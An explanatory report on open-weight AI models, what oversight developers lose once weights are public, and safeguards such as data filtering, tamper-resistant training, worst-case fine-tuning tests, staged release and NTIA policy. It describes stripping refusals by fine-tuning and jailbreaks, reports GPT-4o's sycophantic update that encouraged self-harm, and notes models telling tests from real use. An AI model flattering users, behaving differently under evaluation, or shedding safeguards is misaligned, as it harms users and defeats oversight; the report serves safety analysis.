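# Open-weight AI models and the limits of post-deployment oversight

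## What a developer can no longer do once the weights are public

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most people instead use AI through an app such as ChatGPT, which sends their words to a model that stays on computers the developer controls. This lets the developer monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests, fix faults and shut the model down. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do almost none of this to the copies that other people hold.

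### Weights, access and openness

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a user types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many steps of arithmetic, and turns the result back into words. Different weights give different answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey whose advisers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The resulting weights are stored in files that are easy to copy.

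Anyone who has the files can also train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it uses a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as texts in a minority language or medical notes. Fine-tuning takes much less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, predicts that the gap in cost will keep widening.

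Access to AI models ranges from fully closed to fully open, with several levels in between. Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. Others are available through an app, like the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. A few APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. An open-weight release makes the weights themselves public.

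Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that puts few conditions on using or changing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. The distinction matters a good deal to researchers who want to rebuild or study a model, but much less for oversight, because keeping the training data secret and the licence strict does not make a model any easier to recall.

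### The host's tools, one by one

NTIA names three consequences of releasing weights. People can customise the model in ways the developer never planned. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with it. People can also run the model on their own or rented computers without sending the developer any data. Together, these consequences remove every tool the developer would have if it hosted the model.

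The developer first loses the ability to see how the model is used, which most of its other tools depend on. Requests to a hosted model go to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, limit how many each customer sends, and look for odd patterns. When someone downloads the model, their requests stay on their own machine. Many users want this privacy, and NTIA gives health care and finance as fields where organisations have good reason to keep their data in-house. There is no obvious way to give a hospital this privacy without also giving it to a criminal, because both get it by running the model on their own machines.

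Filters are separate programs that a host runs around the model. One reads the incoming request, another reads the answer, and either can block it. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as well worth doing, but also says that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the filters off. That leaves the model's trained habit of refusing, which is part of the weights and can be removed by a user through fine-tuning.

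A host can also check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. Developers call these identity checks "know your customer", a phrase borrowed from banking. Downloaded weights run without an account. Even if a website asked for a name before the download, the developer would not know who later received copies from that person.

A developer also can no longer repair every copy of the model. When a host finds a fault, it changes the model in one place, and every user has the new version at the next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but businesses that built products on the old one inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues note, and nobody can guarantee that they will update. Models fine-tuned from the old version are even harder to fix, because correcting the original does not change them.

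Last, a host can withdraw a model altogether. Toh and Jain (2026), who argue against publishing the most capable models in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list much the same tools but specify that the developer loses each one "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes weights and also runs its own service keeps every tool over the service. The tools fail for people who leave the service to run their own copy, who will include the hospital and the people the developer most wanted to watch.

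### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

OpenAI still had the older weights, and users could reach GPT-4o only through a hosted service. By restoring the older version, OpenAI changed the model for all its users, including those who had never heard of the problem and those who liked the flattery.

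That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sibling, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the larger model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. (Downloads are a poor guide to users. One firm's servers may fetch the same files again and again, while a copy that someone passes on by hand never enters the count.)

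If someone had found GPT-4o's fault in gpt-oss-120b that autumn, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, removed the old one from its page and asked everyone to switch. A careful company would have switched, probably after some weeks of testing. A hobbyist might never have seen the notice. Anyone with a fine-tuned version would have had to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, and anyone who preferred the faulty model could have kept it for good. OpenAI did fine-tune the gpt-oss models adversarially to test what a bad actor could make of them, which is a sensible precaution when a release can't be recalled.

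This comparison shows only a limited advantage of hosting a model. Hosting made the bad release of GPT-4o reversible but did not prevent it. OpenAI had every technical means of watching the model, and in this account outsiders still identified the problem.

### What control remains

A developer can still ask platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub to delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider such deletion a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who presumably won't search elsewhere. But it doesn't remove copies on private disks, and anyone with such a copy can upload it somewhere else.

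In 2023, the French company Mistral AI released a model called Mixtral 8x7B without relying on a hosting platform. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. No central server holds the file, so there is nowhere to send a takedown request. According to NTIA, the purpose of this design is to evade control by any one party. If Mistral had changed its mind a week later, it could have stopped sharing its own copy, but people who already had the file would have gone on sharing theirs.

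A licence can forbid certain uses, or forbid passing the model on, and a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect will probably comply. NTIA describes such terms as hard to enforce. The developer can no longer see how the model is used, so before it can act on a breach, it has to learn that the breach happened and find out who was responsible. After a release like Mixtral's, it has no list of users to start from.

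A model's size also limits where people can run it. A model with 50 billion parameters, roughly Mixtral's size, takes up 100 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is far more memory than the graphics card in an ordinary home computer has, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger. People who run very large models, or serve any model to many users, tend to rent machines in commercial data centres. NTIA therefore expects legal measures such as takedown requests to work better on large, heavily used models than on small ones.

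Hardware requirements are also an unreliable limit on who can run a model. Users can store each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 50 billion parameters fits into 25 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A user who needs only a few answers can tolerate a slow machine. If the model runs in a data centre, the centre's owner has the power to inspect what a user is doing or cut them off, and the developer can only ask the owner to act.

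### Closed models fail too

Hosting a model does not prevent misuse. People "jailbreak" hosted models by finding wordings that get around the refusals, and they share these wordings online. Toh and Jain cite a team that stripped the safeguards from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. If safeguard failure were the only concern, open and closed models would differ only in degree.

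A jailbreak of a hosted model passes through the developer's servers every time someone uses it, so the developer can record it, notice the pattern, close the account and block the method for everyone else. Toh and Jain write that the provider of a closed model can also detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model, but that neither is possible with open weights. An attacker who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model works on a private machine and has to succeed only once. The altered model no longer needs a jailbreak to answer harmful requests, and the attacker can give it to people who would not know how to alter a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

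A developer that can detect misuse doesn't always detect it. The developer may not look, or may look and miss it, and a customer may be using somebody else's account to avoid being identified.

### How misuse comes to light

When the developer cannot see the misuse, someone else has to find the results. For sexual images of children, that is often the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that is legally permitted to view such material and works to find it online and have it removed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) contains the fullest account of how offenders use AI. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 videos that year, up from 13 the year before. Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives an IWF count of 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026, compared with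 4,512 for the whole of 2025.

The IWF calls open-source models, meaning those that anyone can download and adapt, "the tool of choice" for these offenders. They run on the offender's own computer, and nobody moderates them. Much of the trade is in LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a model produces without changing its original weights. An ordinary home computer can train one in as little as 15 minutes. In December 2025, analysts counted 202 custom models on a single dark web forum, some of which imitated real, identified victims. Because the files are small and work offline, they survive most attempts to remove them.

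IWF analysts saw these offenders warn each other against using cloud-based services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them. The offenders cite surveillance, data retention and the risk of being traced. The tools available to a host therefore deter at least some people, but those people moved to models without a host and do not seem to have stopped. The evidence comes from dark web communities with a strong interest in anonymity, so other offenders may be less careful.

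The counts call for more caution than the headlines suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14% above 2024's. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, and a drop of over a third in still images the following year. The drop more likely reflects a shift in analysts' attention than a fall in the number of images offenders made, since the tools were getting better and easier to use. The IWF says on its page on AI-generated material that the totals depend partly on where analysts are looking and on what the public reports.

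The count also misses material that stays on a private disk or travels through encrypted networks, and the IWF believes that there are significantly more custom models than it can observe. The IWF also cannot say how many of the 8,029 items came from open-weight models. An image file sometimes records the software that made it, but offenders can remove that record. The claim about the "tool of choice" therefore rests on what analysts read in forums and see people exchange. Casper and colleagues make a similar claim about modified open-weight image models, but the IWF is among their sources, so the two claims should not count as fully independent.

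The victims of a cyberattack are the first to notice it. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main findings. Since September the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks carried out largely by AI agents. The attackers combine "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software that security testers wrote to find holes in their own clients' systems. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

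According to the NCSC, the AI makes attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. That fits an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, described in a July 2026 Lawfare commentary. The evaluators found the model competitive with the leading closed models of the time on structured security tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

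Martin's account of the post does not give the number of attacks or separate those that used open models from those that went through resellers. Such a breakdown would be hard to produce because a victim's records show what an intruder did but may not show which model was used to plan it. The agency also says that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect but later ones may not be, in which case reports could fall while attacks rise.

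Attackers can also avoid the developer's checks on hosted models by going through resellers, but that traffic still reaches the developer's servers, where the developer can search for it and close the accounts. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, the only records are the victim's and the attacker's own.

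## Safeguards built into the weights and ways to trace copies

A developer that cannot monitor its model after release can still take precautions beforehand. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, make the model harder to modify, test what a hostile user could turn it into, and widen access gradually. It can also mark the weights so that someone who later finds a copy can identify its source.

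### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from trillions of words of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. This leaves the knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again. If the harmful material was never in the pretraining data, an attacker has to teach it to the model from the beginning.

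In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used another language model to extract a list of terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Their filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier could then clear the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. These made up about 8% of all documents, and many were harmless.

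The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that border on bioweapons work but are harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that models could guess and added a harder version in which the model does not see the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

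The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This second finding may be more useful to a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own notes.

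Filtering does not stop a model from using information a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and included the relevant passage in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, blocked the models from using the passages. But no defence they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

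How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows biology might likewise use a search engine better than one that doesn't. They know of no test of this in large models.

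Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other teams filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or willing to comply without precise knowledge, whereas it learns a technical fact from a small number of documents that a filter can catch. Hacking is harder to filter for because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

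The effect of filtering training data also depends on how it is done. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two models did about equally well on biology.

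Developers of biological models, which work on protein or DNA sequences, already filter training data as a safeguard. Evo 2's training data leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. Yet according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), no one had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in biological models before the paper's own experiments. The paper also cites encouraging work on language models, in which filtering cut the unwanted ability more in larger models. But those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and the biggest open-weight models are now hundreds of times larger.

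### Training a model to resist change

Data filtering takes place before a model is trained. Many researchers have instead tried to protect finished models by training them against simulated attacks or by erasing particular knowledge (called unlearning). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still rates filtering the safer option because finished models lack robust safeguards.

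Papers that introduce these methods often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only around several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Part of this gap arises because one step usually processes a batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* uses 16 examples per step, and at that rate 5,000 examples take only about 310 steps. Tens of thousands of examples would still take well over a thousand steps, which is more than the best defences lasted.

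The choice of attacks probably explains much of the rest, since the people who design a defence also decide what to test it against. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a model in which most weights are open to users but a small safety-critical part is protected. Its tests exclude attacks on that part, on the grounds that they require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may well be true, but the reported resistance then holds only against attackers who don't target the protected part. Defences that do last also tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

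Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, because someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run more. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so "minutes" looks optimistic for the strongest defences, at least on that hardware. Renting the chips for those 34 chip-hours is still cheap, however.

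Attackers may find good training data harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to build, and they are deliberately harmless. Dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how good the data must be for an attack to work, so the difficulty of getting it is only a plausible barrier.

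Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A 20-fold increase in a computing bill of tens of dollars would not stop a serious attacker, but needing 20 times as much data might if the data is scarce.

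### Testing the worst version before release

OpenAI assumed that some users would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, and studied what the model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

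They compared these versions with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time. They also compared the biology version with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally scored above other open-weight models, often by a small margin. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Its hacking results were weaker. It never beat o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless the testers gave hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the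 release might add a little biological capability to what was already public, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

OpenAI's comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training and so underestimated what attackers could already get elsewhere. But a real attacker might have got further than OpenAI did, since OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools and did not try adding back the documents it had filtered out.

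Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with the last can make every release look like a small step, even as the series reaches a dangerous level. The results also describe a model from August 2025, so they offer little reassurance about a much stronger one.

OpenAI did specify whom it was worried about, but Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that most misuse tests leave the attacker's skills, money and time vague, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

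Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for each of ten organisations' most downloaded 2025 model, as of that October. Six of the organisations mentioned safety-related data curation, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with worst-case tests, and the researchers knew of none for any other frontier open-weight model. Companies may have run tests that they did not report.

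That survey predates much larger releases such as Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta announced in October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is unclear whether developers have since adopted OpenAI's practice, but people are still arguing for it, which suggests that it is not yet routine. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard form on which developers would state whether testing had confirmed that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing a necessary step before any frontier release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly.

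### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Until it publishes them, it has all of a host's tools. If it lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, it can also see what they try to train the model to do.

Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a change for the company, whose documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for in the 2025 survey.

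A trial period before the weights are released shows how people behave while the developer is watching. The offenders the IWF observed avoid hosted services because they could be watched there, and would presumably wait for the download. Staging a release is better suited to finding faults, or misuse by people who are careless about being seen. It also gives defenders time to prepare.

Some technical schemes could prolong the middle stage. The developer might publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the full model alone. But the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Another scheme would encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has approved. Casper and colleagues report that existing tools for this handle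 models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open-weight models have thousands of times more.

### Recognising a copy

Once the weights are public, a watermark can help an investigator identify a suspicious model. Some watermarks put a pattern into the text a model produces, but these often depend on separate software that the user can leave out. Others are built into the weights, as a faint numerical signature or an unusual response to a particular input. Even these can fade when people fine-tune, compress or merge models, which they routinely do for innocent reasons.

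Ancestry tests, which need no embedded mark, statistically compare the weights of two models to estimate whether they came from separate training runs. Comparing one pair takes little computation, but 2,000 models make about two million pairs, and Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models in a day. Existing methods are also less reliable when a model blends several parents or when someone has deliberately disguised its origin.

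A third technique, proof of training, would let a developer show cryptographically that it had, for example, left certain documents out of the training data. It currently requires far too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters.

Methods for tracing copies could help a developer enforce a licence or help the police connect a seized model to its source, but identifying a copy does not affect how well it works. Most ancestry tests also require access to the weights, so they are of little use against a model on a private disk.

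### Inferring misuse from elsewhere

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what they can still see after release. A developer can study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people are probably doing with the downloaded ones, and can examine modified versions that people post publicly. Companies can also share warnings and incident reports. Tse and colleagues concede that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap".

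Misuse observed on hosted services is a biased sample, because it comes from people who chose a hosted service or did not know better. It may reveal a new kind of fraud fairly early, but it is a poor guide to how common that fraud is among people running their own copies.

Tse and colleagues also want hosting platforms to take over some of the identity checks and monitoring that developers can no longer do. Platforms can do this for downloads and for models that run on their machines, but they do not reliably apply a model's use restrictions to modified versions that people upload.

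### Which tools come back

Data filtering comes closest to restoring one of the controls a host has over a model. It does part of the job of refusals and output filters in subjects where the developer knows in advance what to leave out of the training data, and users cannot simply switch it off. Tamper-resistant training has the same aim but has been less successful so far. Staged release lets the developer monitor use, check customers and make repairs, but only until the weights are released. After that, the developer can detect some kinds of misuse through indirect monitoring and identify copies by their watermarks, but these methods do not reveal who is responsible for the misuse or what a copy's owner does with it.

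None of these methods lets a developer cut off a user who runs a private copy, repair every copy, or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model whose risks they class as unacceptable. If the danger becomes clear only after release, they have no way to recall the model and turn to "ecosystem-level responses". In practice, this means asking platforms to take copies down and strengthening defences that don't depend on the model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.

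## Government monitoring and the NTIA report of July 2024

Every safeguard discussed so far depends on what a developer chooses to do. A government can forbid companies in its territory to publish weights, and it can regulate the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory supplies. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and recommend a policy. The department gave the work to NTIA, which asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, nine months after the order (NTIA fact sheet, 2024).

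The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. They might do so by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, which makes sense for open weights because anyone can modify them.

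### Marginal risk as a test

NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models rather than their total risk. Marginal risk is the risk that publishing the weights adds to existing risk, and NTIA set three conditions for it.

NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal, meaning additional, only if it meets three conditions. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model that can help someone make a poison. First, people must not be able to get the same help just as easily from a closed model. Second, the help must go beyond what a search engine or a smaller AI model provides. Third, it must go beyond what people can already get from open-weight models they have downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies. NTIA applies the third condition mainly to policies that would restrict weights, because a restriction achieves little once an equally capable model is openly available.

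NTIA adds that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. The third condition still has the weakness that OpenAI's researchers saw in their own comparison, because a series of models, each a small step beyond the last, might all pass the test.

The test also leaves out some of the best-documented harm. NTIA used a lower limit of 10 billion parameters but acknowledges that offenders make sexual images of children with models well below that size. Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, too. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

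### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the release of model weights through outright bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make a weapon. But it would hamper safety research and could push investment and talent abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

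At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote open models through subsidies and procurement. That would put the least burden on developers and help researchers and small firms, but the government would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to respond.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and build the capacity to act on them. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also believed that a ban at that point would have cut off much of the research that could settle the question.

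This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024. NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could find on the internet. But the later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Although doing well on such tests is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon, NTIA's 2024 finding can no longer be assumed to hold.

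### Collect, evaluate, act

The monitoring plan in NTIA's *Recommendations* has three steps. In the first, the government collects evidence. It encourages audits of advanced models, and requires them where it has the authority. Closed models matter most in this step because they usually gain capabilities first, so testing the best of them shows what open-weight models may be able to do later. The government also pays for research and keeps a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. Some indicators may be social rather than technical, such as how easily people can buy a certain material.

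Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to consider a model's training data, the tasks it can perform and how many people use it, as well as its parameter count and computing power. They would also track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

If an indicator crosses its threshold, the government considers acting. It might require a licence before release, or let the public use a model only through a hosted service. NTIA would reserve such restrictions for cases where the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It would often prefer measures that don't restrict the models themselves, such as improving email filters against fraud or controlling dangerous materials.

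NTIA set no thresholds, leaving that to specialists in each risk. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous capability had been developed or released, which is too late for an open-weight model. NTIA's main answer to this problem is to test closed models, but this works only if a closed model has the capability before an open one does and someone examines it in time.

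### One cell of the matrix

An appendix illustrates how the process might work for a single risk, that a foundation model helps a malicious person in the United States make a weapon. Evaluators begin by testing leading open and closed models to see how much help they give. They then ask how much training a person would still need and where that person could get the materials. The two answers lead to a cell in this table:

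| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

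Option 0 is to do nothing. For specific classes of model, option 1 restricts both open weights and access to closed models. Option 2 restricts particular materials, and option 3 puts security controls on the services customers use to fine-tune closed models.

Suppose the evaluators find that someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with a model's help, using legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier. The matrix cell for this case is "1 or 2", so the agency responsible should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. The matrix does not specify which, and the agency may recommend neither.

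If the government regulates the materials and requires licences for buyers and sellers, the case moves to the bottom row of the table, where the entry for a master's degree is 0, and the model can stay public. Light regulation, such as tracking purchases, would leave the entry at "1 or 2". If a later model lets an average adult make the weapon, even heavy regulation of the materials is no longer enough, and the only option left in the table is to restrict models.

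The matrix does not account for whether the capability has already reached an open-weight model. If it has, option 1 could limit only new releases and hosted services, not the copies people already have. The matrix also does not include the marginal-risk test, so the agency would have to apply it separately. NTIA offered the matrix as a template rather than a finished policy, but both omissions matter for open weights.

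### The policymaking runway

NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and the same capability appearing in open-weight ones. A restriction can keep the capability out of open-weight models only if the government detects it and then decides what to do before the runway ends.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven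 months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

The range describes the best open-weight model AISI tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, partly because it has few such networks and they contain no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

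Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though repeated attempts won't help if the model can't do a required step.

Estimates for AI in general are less precise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. AISI's *Trends Report* gives 4 to 8 months, based on outside data. Because the two figures come from different measurements, comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the lag has shrunk. AISI's own cyber tests are better evidence that the lag has shrunk at all.

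NTIA took nine months to go from order to report. That is shorter than much of Epoch's range for the lag between closed and open models, but longer than AISI's entire range for hacking. On AISI's estimates, open models would match a closed model's hacking ability before a review of that length ended, even if the government detected the ability on the day the closed model came out. NTIA's report recommended continued monitoring, and any restriction would still have had to be drafted and defended in court.

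The comparison is a little unfair, because NTIA was starting from scratch. Agreeing on thresholds and responses beforehand is meant to make the next decision faster, and the government has since shown that it can move more quickly. In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had yet seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June, and his administration had finished a testing framework by early August, about four months after the jumps. That is the short end of AISI's estimate, but AISI cautions that its figures are not a forecast of whether or when open-weight models will match the April jumps.

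A US ban on publishing model weights, however quickly imposed, would not bind Chinese developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Once a Chinese developer had published a model with a given capability, restricting an American model with the same capability would fail NTIA's third condition. NTIA anticipated this and called for international agreement on restrictions.

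The lag between closed and open-weight models is still useful to people who have no power to restrict anything. AISI treats it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Four months is enough to repair a good deal of software, at least in organisations that install updates promptly.

### What became of the recommendations

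President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*). NTIA's report was then less than six months old. The new administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan came closer to the policy of promoting openness. It encouraged open-weight models, left the decision to publish with developers and assigned NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. It also kept some monitoring, calling for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test advanced models for national security risks.

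In June 2026 the administration became more cautious. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can volunteer such a model for government examination for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems.

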